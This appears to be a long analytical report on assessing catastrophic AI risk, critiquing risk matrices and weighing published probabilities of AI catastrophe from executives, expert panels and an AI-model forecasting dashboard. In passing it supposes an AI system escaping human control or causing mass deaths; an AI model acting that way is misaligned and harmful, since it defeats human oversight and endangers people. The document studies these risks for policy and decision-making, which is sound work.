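The "chronic" label suits misinformation or a gradual loss of competitiveness, which the government has given as examples of harm from AI, but not a sudden catastrophe. Officials could count a pandemic that terrorists start with a model's help under an existing entry, but no entry obviously covers an AI system that escapes human control. In February 2026, the minister Dan Jarvis answered a parliamentary question about whether the next edition would include such scenarios. He said in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the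 Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps a separate AI risk register that already includes them. A legislator who relies on the national matrix therefore can't compare loss of control with a pandemic or a power cut.

Even if AI were on the matrix, the reasonable worst-case rule could exclude the tail. Suppose events C and D in the four-event example are two outcomes of the same threat, an engineered pandemic that would probably kill 100,000 people but might kill 100 million. Officials could reasonably exclude D as a highly unlikely extreme and plot only C. That may be sensible for planning hospital capacity, but D accounts for 1,000 of the 1,100 expected deaths a year from this threat. Someone using the matrix to decide whether to release a model that could cause such a pandemic would therefore miss 91% of the expected deaths.

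### Four events in a five-by-five grid

The next table places all four events on a grid like the register's, using their yearly probabilities and a top impact level that starts at 1,000 deaths. The last column multiplies the likelihood and impact levels, as organisations often do when they want a single ranking.

| Event | Expected deaths per year | Likelihood level | Impact level | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
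| A | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 10 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| C | 100 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The scores rank B first, A second, and C and D tied for last, which is nearly the reverse of their order by expected loss. A company that followed this ranking would pay for safeguards against A before D, although D's expected loss is 1,000 times A's.

C and D share a cell even though D's expected loss is ten times C's. The cell holds every probability below 0.2% and every death toll of 1,000 or more, so D could become almost 200 times as likely without leaving it. Its expected loss would rise from 1,000 deaths a year to nearly 200,000, but a director who compared this year's matrix with last year's would see no change.

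The scores also depend on the period over which likelihood is measured. Over the register's five years, A's chance rises to 41% and C's to 0.5%, so each moves up one likelihood level and scores 10. B stays at 15 and D at 5, which leaves D alone in last place. If C were a deliberate attack, officials would use two years instead, and its chance would be 0.1999%, just low enough to stay in the bottom band. It would therefore be in a different cell from an accident with the same yearly probability and death toll.

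B's score depends on how the analyst treats values on the boundary between two levels. A probability of exactly 1% could belong to level 2 or level 3, and on the register's scale exactly 1,000 deaths is level 4, not 5. B can therefore score 8, 10, 12 or 15. It may tie with A or score nearly twice as high.

### Why matrices misrank risks

Other risk matrices have these problems too. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. This is because each cell covers a range of expected losses. On the UK scales, a risk with likelihood 3 and impact 3 has an expected loss of between 0.4 and 10 deaths per period. With impact 4, the range is 2 to 50. The ranges overlap, so a risk in the higher-impact cell may have the smaller expected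 loss.

C and D show what Cox calls "range compression", where a matrix gives the same rating to risks of very different sizes. He also found that matrices can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than chance, when the more severe risks are also the less frequent ones. The four events follow this pattern. The scores put only one of the six pairs of events in the right order (B above A), get four wrong and leave C and D tied. Tossing a coin for each pair would get three right on average. AI risks probably follow the same pattern, since small incidents are far more common than catastrophes.

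Part of the error comes from multiplying the levels, which should be added when the scales are logarithmic. If a risk is one step less likely than another but one step more harmful, the two have roughly the same expected loss, because the two fivefold changes cancel. So a risk at likelihood 1 and impact 5 is about as large as one at 3 and 3. Both add up to 6, but their products are 5 and 9, so multiplication scores rare catastrophes too low compared with middling risks. Addition would improve the ranking by putting A, C and D level at 6, with B at 8. B would still come first, because the impact scale stops at 1,000 deaths and doesn't reflect how many more people C and D would kill.

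Most matrices also colour their cells, and Cox set out conditions for doing this consistently. Every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green one. A small increase in a risk should not move it straight from green to red. Cells should share a colour if the risks in them are of similar size.

On a UK-style grid, the first condition rules out both red and green for the cell that holds C and D. The cell can't be red because it also includes trivial risks, such as a one-in-a-billion chance of 2,000 deaths. That is an expected loss of 0.000002 deaths, far less than for many risks in the green corner of the grid. The cell can't be green because the cell for the most likely and most harmful risks, which is surely red, includes a 26% chance of 1,000 deaths. That is 260 expected deaths, fewer than D's 1,000. The cell must therefore be yellow, which in many companies means "monitor,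 reduce if possible". A consistently coloured matrix would assign that response to the event that accounts for 90% of the expected loss.

### Matrices in the oil and gas industry

Many published risk matrices don't meet even the basic conditions. Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel searched a database of petroleum engineering papers and found 30 that recommend risk matrices as best practice and show one in use. According to JPT's summary of the study, *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, most of the 30 papers had matrices with inconsistently coloured cells, where some red cells held smaller risks than some yellow ones. Since red usually means that a company must act, a company that follows such a matrix can spend money on the wrong risk.

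Five of the 30 papers numbered their categories downwards, so that 1 was the most likely or most serious. This can change the ranking. If the four events are numbered this way, B scores 3 (3 × 1), C and D score 5 (5 × 1), and A scores 8 (2 × 4). The lowest score is now the worst, so C and D rank above A, whereas with upward numbering they ranked below it. Adding the levels instead of multiplying them gives the same order in both directions.

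The three researchers also varied the boundaries between categories and found that a small change could greatly alter the ranking. They had no established rule for choosing the boundaries, and many practitioners use the ones in their company's guidelines. The top category is a particular problem because it has no upper limit. In one example it starts at $20 million, so it would also include a loss 2,500 times as large, $50 billion, which is about the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo oil well blowout in 2010.

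The study examined matrices in papers, not the decisions companies based on them, so it doesn't show how much money the errors cost. But the researchers looked for published scientific evidence that matrices improve risk management decisions and found none.

### What people understand from a matrix

Experiments on whether people can read a matrix are more encouraging, within limits. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people in the UK, using the register's five likelihood bands and hypothetical flood risks.

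In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw the risks in one of four formats: a standard matrix with rectangular cells, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high end, or a short paragraph of text. They answered eight basic questions, such as which of two risks was more likely, and 18 that required harder comparisons, such as which risk a flood scheme had reduced more. To make the harder comparisons, they had to understand that the steps on the scales were not equal.

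People who saw a matrix got nearly seven of the eight basic questions right on average, but fewer than eight of the 18 comparisons. Only those who saw the logarithmic matrix did reliably better on the comparisons than people who read text, and the difference was small (7.75 correct answers against 7.21). People who saw the standard matrix averaged 7.60, and those who saw the square one averaged 7.20.

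The second experiment, with 1,273 people, tested the labels on the scales. Some people saw levels numbered 1 to 5, and others saw geometric labels (1, 5, 25, 125 and 625). Sutherland and colleagues told both groups that each level was five times the one before. They also varied whether the explanation of the levels was in a separate key or built into the matrix or text. The table gives the average number of correct comparisons out of 18.

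| Labels and key | Standard matrix | Logarithmic matrix | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, separate key | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1 to 5, built in | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1 to 625, separate key | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
| 1 to 625, built in | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

The labels made by far the biggest difference. People with geometric labels averaged 10.39 correct answers, against 7.61 for the others. The effect size, Cohen's f, was 0.41, where 0.1 counts as small. Some questions were about how many times more likely one risk was than another, and people could read those answers straight off the geometric labels. The effect was still 0.34 without those questions. People with geometric labels did very slightly worse on the basic questions, perhaps because the numbers were unfamiliar.

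The format mattered much less, with an effect of 0.09 on the comparison questions, and no two formats differed reliably once the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Text with geometric labels and a separate key did about as well as the best matrix and clearly better than a matrix labelled 1 to 5. Both kinds of matrix beat text overall when the basic questions were included. Building the explanation into the format seemed to help with matrices but hurt with text, probably because it made the sentences in the text long and dense.

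A company that already has a matrix could therefore improve it with little effort by changing the numbers along the edges. Some readers may object, since 42% of participants preferred the 1-to-5 labels and 35% the geometric ones, but people who had used the geometric labels throughout the experiment were about as likely to prefer them as the 1-to-5 labels. Since at least 2023, the UK register has drawn its cells larger towards the high end, which helps less than changing the numbers, but it still numbers its levels 1 to 5.

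Geometric labels also make it safe to multiply. C and D would each score 625 (1 × 625), the same as A (125 × 5), and B would score 15,625 (25 × 625). This ranks the risks the same way as adding the ordinary levels. Both methods still give the same score to any two risks in the same cell, whatever the labels.

The experiments don't show how well a board would do with a real matrix. Participants saw only one or two risks at a time, and 95 risks in paragraphs of text would be much harder to use than 95 numbers on a grid. The participants were members of the public, and the first experiment found no effect of format among the few who had used matrices before. Sutherland and colleagues didn't test colours. Participants also didn't have to compare probabilities like 0.1% and 0.001%, since both fall in the lowest band. Even with the best combination of format and labels, people got almost 40% of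 the comparisons wrong.

### Likelihood and severity bands for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting AI risks into much coarser bands, such as orders of magnitude, where each band is ten times the one before. Probabilistic risk assessment comes from nuclear power and aerospace. Engineers trace the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely and how harmful each one is. In a power station, they can combine the known failure rates of pumps and valves. An AI model doesn't divide into parts like these, and the worst outcomes have little or no history, so Wisakanto and colleagues think estimating a band is more realistic than estimating an exact probability.

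In this framework, assessors start from aspects of an AI system, such as its capabilities and knowledge, and trace how these could lead to harm to society. They choose a likelihood band and a severity band for each risk and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the results into a report card for the whole system. Assessors estimate absolute risk, so their results would show a gradual build-up of risk that a series of marginal comparisons can miss. The UK government, by contrast, treats AI as a risk for which probabilistic assessment works less well. Both could be right, because the government is considering AI's long-term effects on the whole country, while the framework is used to assess particular systems.

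Order-of-magnitude bands would fix much of the problem in the four-event example if the scales extend far enough. The bands below are illustrative and do not come from the framework.

| Event | Yearly likelihood | Deaths | Expected deaths per year for risks in this cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10–100% | 10–100 | 1–100 |
| B | 1–10% | 1,000–10,000 | 10–1,000 |
| C | 0.1–1% | 100,000–1 million | 100–10,000 |
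| D | 0.001–0.01% | 100 million–1 billion | 1,000–100,000 |

C and D now have separate cells, and adding each event's likelihood and severity levels ranks all four events correctly. The grid needs 40 cells instead of 25, with five likelihood bands and eight severity bands. Its bands are twice as wide as the UK register's, but it handles these risks much better because the register's main weakness for tail risk is where its scales stop.

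The ranges in the last column still overlap, so neighbours such as C and D may be ranked in the wrong order. Two risks in the same cell can also differ almost a hundredfold in expected loss. This is still more precise than the original grid, where D's expected loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to an unlimited number of deaths. If the assessors' estimate for D is wrong by a factor of a thousand, D will be in the wrong cell however well the grid is designed.

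### Discussion and triage

Defenders of matrices usually say they help people discuss risks and decide which ones need closer study. Sutherland and colleagues note that risk managers often use a matrix as a prompt to think through what could happen and what they could do about it. Oil companies commonly fill theirs in at meetings with contractors and partners, and the UK government has panels of outside experts challenge its scores. If one director rates the likelihood of an AI-enabled attack as 1 and another rates it as 4, they have found a disagreement they would have missed if both had called it "very low", and they can then compare their assumptions.

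The defence is also stronger when the decision doesn't depend on the exact ranking. The UK government describes its register as a planning tool, and prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services. A stockpile of medical supplies is useful in several of the emergencies on the grid, whichever has the largest expected loss. But an AI company choosing between a safeguard against C and one against D does need to know how the two risks rank.

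A company could avoid most of the ranking problems by using the matrix for triage and sending every risk in the top impact row for a full numerical assessment, however unlikely the risk looks. C and D would both go through, so it wouldn't matter that they share a cell. B would go through too, which would add some work. The company would use the matrix only to make sure that nobody drops a possible catastrophe because its likelihood level is 1.

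Some flaws would remain even with longer scales, geometric labels and consistent colours. A risk usually has many possible outcomes, but a matrix shows it as a single point. Cox argues that nobody can categorise severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain, and that two users may rate the same risk in opposite ways. One analyst might plot the typical result of a cyber attack and another the worst they can imagine. Plotting several outcomes helps, but then the number of entries affects how serious the risk looks. If analysts split event B into ten equally likely variants, each has a probability of 0.1% and falls to likelihood 1 on the UK-style grid. Ten scores of 5 then replace one score of 15, though the total risk is the same.

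A board also can't use a matrix alone to decide how to divide its budget. Cox concludes that the categories are not enough to allocate resources effectively. Suppose a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people has a 0.004% chance per year, and a safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent an expected 2,000 deaths a year, but the matrix would look the same because the risk would stay in the same order-of-magnitude band. To compare that safeguard with another, the board would need figures for its cost and the estimated change in probability.

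## Can a numerical probability of catastrophe be trusted and used?

In September 2026, a board that looked up the probability of an AI catastrophe could find figures from 0.01% to 25%. Some of this range reflects real disagreement, but much of it exists because the figures refer to different events over different periods.

### What a complete statement contains

A figure such as 2% is usable only if the reader knows what would happen, by when, under what conditions, and in whose judgment. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) contains forecasts that meet this standard. The median estimate from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity was a 0.3% annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. It rose to 1.5% if AI language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work. A decision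 maker can see both the absolute risk and the increase from the new abilities, which is 1.2 percentage points, or 1,200 expected deaths a year.

A forecast of AI catastrophe depends partly on what governments and companies do about the danger, which is easy to forget when citing the number. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey of AI experts and other forecasters in May and June 2026. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. A legislator who cites a low forecast as a reason not to regulate may therefore be relying on a figure that is low because the forecasters expected regulation.

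### Amodei, Hubinger, a panel and four models

Two of the best-known estimates come from people at Anthropic. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

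The other two come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). One is the median forecast of the institute's expert panel, and the other is from its new dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), where AI models make the forecasts.

| Whose judgment | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% |
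| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Expert panel (median) | AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years | By 2030 | 0.3% |
| | | By 2050 | 2% |
| | | By 2100 | 5% |
| AIRO (median of four AI models) | AI is the proximate cause of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | 12 months | 0.01% |
| | | By 2030 | 0.47% |
| | | By 2050 | 6% |
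| | | By 2100 | 12.3% |

The meaning of Amodei's figure has already changed as people have repeated it. The institute's announcement of AIRO gives it as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, but the quote in Axios mentions neither extinction nor decades.

Amodei's 25% is 83 times the panel's 0.3%, but the two numbers alone don't show whether they disagree, because most of the gap could come from the choice of period and outcome. The panel's figure rises to 5% if the period runs to 2100 instead of 2030, which leaves Amodei's figure five times higher. The choice of outcome could easily explain that difference. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance of a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. That is 31 times the figure for the death of a tenth of humanity. An AI-assisted dictatorship would presumably also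 count as things going really badly, even if it killed no one.

A low cutoff also explains an alarming result in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance each of leading to catastrophe by 2030. But a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses could count as a catastrophe. A million deaths is far fewer than a tenth of humanity, which is more than 800 million people, and $100 billion is less than the roughly $500 billion that cybercrime already costs each year, by Anterola and colleagues' estimate.

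Hubinger does disagree with the panel. Killing everyone is more extreme than killing a tenth of people, so it should get a lower probability. But Hubinger's figure is at least five times the panel's, because the panel's figure for 2036 can't exceed its 2% for 2050. If the panel's risk builds up evenly between 2030 and 2050, it reaches about 0.8% by September 2036, and Hubinger's figure is at least twelve times as high.

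Different expectations about AI progress may account for part of this gap. The institute also asked its experts to assume rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. Their median forecast was then 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050, compared with 0.08% and 1% if AI remains only a capable assistant. The same interpolation gives about 2% by 2036 for the rapid scenario. Even if Hubinger was assuming rapid progress, at least a fivefold gap remains, and it reflects a disagreement about what happens once such AI exists.

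People also disagree widely when they answer the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who were either concerned or sceptical about AI. The median concerned participant gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (roughly, extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers). The median sceptic gave 0.12%, which is 167 times lower. For a less extreme outcome, the death of more than 60% of humans within some five-year period before 2100, the medians were 32% and 1%, a much smaller ratio but still a large disagreement.

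### How AI models forecast a catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with no more than one from each model family. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale. In September the four were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each week, every model chooses its own web searches, reads the results and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The headline figure is the median of the four forecasts.

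With only four forecasts, the median is the average of the middle two, and it can hide an outlier. For a catastrophe by 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5%, GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5% and the median was 6%. The other two models must therefore have given between 4.5% and 7.5%. So three models roughly agreed, while Opus 5 gave a third of their figures or less. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the models probably learned from much of the same text, they can find the same published forecasts online, and all four come from two companies whose products are part of the risk. The headline figure could also change just because a fifth model was added.

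The 12-month figure of 0.01% is a poor guide to the later ones. If the yearly risk stayed at that level, the total by 2050 would be about 0.24%, but AIRO's figure is 6%, so the models' forecasts evidently imply a steep rise in risk. Even the 12-month figure isn't small by the standards of the four-event example. A 0.01% chance of at least 830 million deaths is an expected loss of at least 83,000 deaths, compared with 1,000 a year for event D.

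AIRO also publishes conditional forecasts. Taken together, the four models' probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 on the assumption that AI capabilities six months later would be at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast. That would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

### What the accuracy record covers

The Forecasting Research Institute trusts AI forecasts mainly because of how AI systems score on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting skill. The test's questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices and economic statistics, and from platforms where people bet on or forecast events. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 the scores of several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting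 tournaments. These were specialised systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, not AIRO's four models as AIRO runs them.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the superforecasters worked largely alone, without their usual discussion and updating. It also points out that an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so some systems may mostly be copying the market. The company has a commercial interest, but the institute also acknowledges that the human baseline is getting old.

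In a newer comparison, the two groups performed about equally well. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

None of this shows that AI models are good at forecasting catastrophes. One ForecastBench question that Good Judgment quotes is whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and the result soon shows whether a forecast was right. But if AIRO's 12-month figure is 100 times too low and the true chance is 1%, there is still a 99% chance that the year will pass without a catastrophe to reveal the error.

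A forecast of AI catastrophe depends on answering conditional questions and predicting AI progress, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes weaknesses in both. AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones about a year before the paper, and nobody yet has a good measure of how much they have improved since. The best human and AI forecasters have also kept underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, which it then did.

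### The case against using these numbers in policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base decisions on any published probability of human extinction from AI. They reason that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and they see only three ways to justify a probability.

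Most estimates of risk rely on past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's accidents from those of similar drivers, but there is no comparable set of cases for extinction by AI. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither is much evidence of whether people can control a superintelligent machine.

A probability can also follow from a theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate the risk from an asteroid larger than any they have observed. Nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress and government.

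That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. As evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to make out on the graph.

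Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the usual remedy, trusting whoever has the best record, doesn't work here because a record can't reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates tail risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does too, except when it is below 1%, in which case they report 1%. If the two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, showing reliably that the first is better takes about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

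They also suspect the published figures are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also give an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster is safer guessing high.

Even a good estimate might not help, because readers interpret the same number differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure was about a thousand times lower.

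They object only to using these forecasts in public policy. They accept that forecasts may be useful to companies, so their argument doesn't imply that an AI company's board should ignore them. They also support forecasts of nearer-term, more measurable outcomes, such as AI's effects on the labour market.

### Decisions without numbers

A board or government that refuses to estimate a probability still has to decide, and its decision implies a judgment about that probability. Suppose delaying the release of an AI system would cost $100 million and reduce the chance of a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. On expected loss alone, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces that chance by more than 1 in 10,000. A board that releases the system on schedule is acting as if the reduction were smaller.

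*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar argument using the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after launch in 1986. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to cite. Risk managers commonly have to use imprecise and contested probabilities based on experts' qualitative judgments, and they have no alternative when doing nothing is one of the options.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible. A reader commenting on their essay asked whether such policies should also be good if the risk is high. It seems they should, because if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small. The break-even calculation shows when disagreement about the risk matters. If everyone's estimate of what a safeguard would achieve is above the break-even point,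 they can agree to adopt it without agreeing on the risk. A cheap measure, such as reporting dangerous incidents, has a low break-even point. A ban on further AI development has a very high one, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against the costliest policies.

The claim that nobody can detect exaggerated tail risks depends on how researchers set the test. In the example given for it, the two forecasters answer separate questions, most of them about fairly likely events. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, and if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Large errors would show up with fewer questions. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, the forecasts were probably too high, because the chance of that result would be only 5% if the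 forecasts were accurate. Researchers could run such tests on events such as dam failures or coups. The more basic objection is that a good record on dam failures might not carry over to AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasters on 38 related questions from the 2022 tournament that now have answers. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the progress that AI actually made on four tests, and experts had given 24.6%. For instance, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same order over the previous 18 months, with superforecasters and the general public underestimating AI progress the most.

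These results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who uses either group's estimates should prefer superforecasters' to AI experts'. They also suggest that the unconditional forecasts of catastrophe may be too low, since the institute's experts gave much higher probabilities when they assumed rapid progress. But across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk. We can't yet tell from the scores whose probability of catastrophe to believe.

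A board deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much the probability of catastrophe changes if it releases the model now instead of after adding another safeguard. Even a trustworthy total would not show this. The panel's 2% by 2050, for example, covers AI from every company for a quarter of a century. The board needs two conditional forecasts that differ only in the release decision. The biorisk study gives a similar pair of figures, which differ in what the models can do.

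### When the argument itself may be wrong

A company might reach a very low probability by argument instead of by survey. For example, its analysts might argue that a model can't cause a particular catastrophe because it lacks several necessary abilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a probability from such an argument holds only if the argument is sound. A complete estimate also has to include the case where it isn't:

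P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

Suppose an argument puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the probability would be 1%.

(0.99 × 0.000001) + (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.00000099 + 0.0001 ≈ 0.000101

The total probability is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the stated figure, and 99% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The argument could be wrong because of a bad theory, a bad model of the problem or a slip in the calculation. A theory failed in 1954, when American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo. They had assumed that one form of the lithium in it would not contribute to the explosion, and the bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as they predicted. Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider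 as their test case, because physicists had calculated the risk that this particle accelerator would cause a disaster.

The formula helps a board decide what to ask for. Refining the argument until it gives one in a billion instead of one in a million leaves the total at about one in 10,000, but the total falls by almost half if outside reviewers halve the chance that the argument is wrong. A second, independent argument helps much more. If each argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 0.01%, and the total falls to about one in 500,000.

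The two figures of 1% are open to question. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no model can estimate the chance that it is itself wrong, so anyone who allows for this is guessing. That is a good reason not to quote the result as if it were precise. But the guesses would have to be far too high for the original figure to be about right. If the risk under a flawed argument were 0.1% instead of 1%, the total would still be eleven times the stated one in a million.

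This correction matters much less for large estimates. With the same 1% chance of error and the same 1% risk if the argument fails, an estimate of 10% becomes 9.9%. Doubt about Hubinger's reasoning could lower his figure as well as raise it.

### Belief and plausibility

Axios observes that inside an AI laboratory, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. Outsiders may hear something more like a measured failure rate for an aircraft. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a way to distinguish these meanings.

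Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Someone asks what the chance of rolling a star is.

- Only one side definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
- Two sides definitely have no star, so up to four could have one. The Plausibility of a star is 4/6.
- One of the three visible sides has a star. If the hidden sides are similar, the probability is 1/3.

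The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes entirely from not knowing the hidden sides. Revealing one of them would narrow the gap, but imagining rolls of the die, however many, would not. If you saw all six sides, Belief, Plausibility and probability would be equal.

For AI risk, Lohn proposes that experts divide their confidence into three parts that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, the three parts are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Two experts who both say "25%" could have very different divisions in mind.

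| | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Expert 2 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.997 |

Both divisions give a probability of 25% if one leaves out the ignorance and compares only the evidence for and against, since 0.001 is a quarter of 0.004. But the first expert claims to know the odds while the second claims to know almost nothing, so a board that hears from the second has much more reason to pay for research before it decides. The board can tell the two cases apart by asking the two questions that Lohn recommends adding: how strong is the evidence that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't?

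The questions are probably more useful to a board than the vocabulary. People interpret even ordinary probability words differently, so a director who hears that a catastrophe has a Plausibility of 0.997 may well think it is almost certain to happen. The three parts are still personal judgments, and they don't determine what to do. For an event that would kill 100 million people, a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997 are compatible with an expected loss of anywhere from 100,000 to 99.7 million lives.

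A range of probabilities can be enough for a decision. Suppose analysts estimate that the yearly chance of an event that would kill 100 million people is between 0.001% and 1%, and a safeguard would halve it. The safeguard would then prevent between 500 and 500,000 expected deaths a year. If the board would pay for it to prevent 500, it can go ahead without a better estimate. If it would pay only to prevent 10,000 or more, a further study would have to find out whether the yearly chance is at least 0.02%.

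### Ranges and trust

Companies may worry that giving a wide range makes them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known test of this. It covers five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment, immigration and global warming. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others also read a statement that the figure was uncertain.

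People who read about the uncertainty noticed it, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from verbal statements of uncertainty, while ranges reduced trust little or not at all. A company disclosing uncertainty would therefore do better to give a range than to write "there is some uncertainty around this figure".

Those experiments used fairly narrow ranges for quantities that statisticians and scientists measure. A range for AI catastrophe might run from 0.001% to 1%, and readers might react quite differently to one that wide. The participants were also members of the public with no decision to make. Still, the result is evidence against leaving out a range merely to protect the company's credibility.

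### Averages of a divided panel

A range can hide the fact that the experts fall into two camps with nobody in between. Suppose ten members of a panel give a 20% chance of catastrophe and the other ten give 0.12%, matching the medians in the institute's collaboration. The average is about 10% and the geometric mean, another common way to combine forecasts, is about 1.5%, but no one on the panel believes either figure. The median is also about 10%, but adding an eleventh concerned expert would raise it to 20%, and adding an eleventh sceptic instead would lower it to 0.12%.

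Averaging forecasts can be useful. On the questions from the 2022 tournament that now have answers, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. If a board thinks the two camps are equally likely to be right, 10% is the correct figure for calculating expected loss.

But a board that sees only "10%" will not know that its experts disagree, or that the figure depends mostly on whom the organisers invited. It could easily mistake the 10% for a consensus and fail to ask why half the panel thinks the danger is more than a hundred times greater than the other half does. A chart with one dot for each expert would show the split. For a large panel, the report could give each camp's median estimate, size and main reasons.

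The camps may still disagree even when the reasons for their disagreement are known. Narayanan and Kapoor cite follow-up research to the 2022 tournament that traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. A board with a release planned for next month can't wait for the camps to agree, but it can ask each one separately how much a proposed safeguard would reduce the risk. If the safeguard is worth its cost even by the sceptics' estimate, the board can adopt it without deciding which camp is right.

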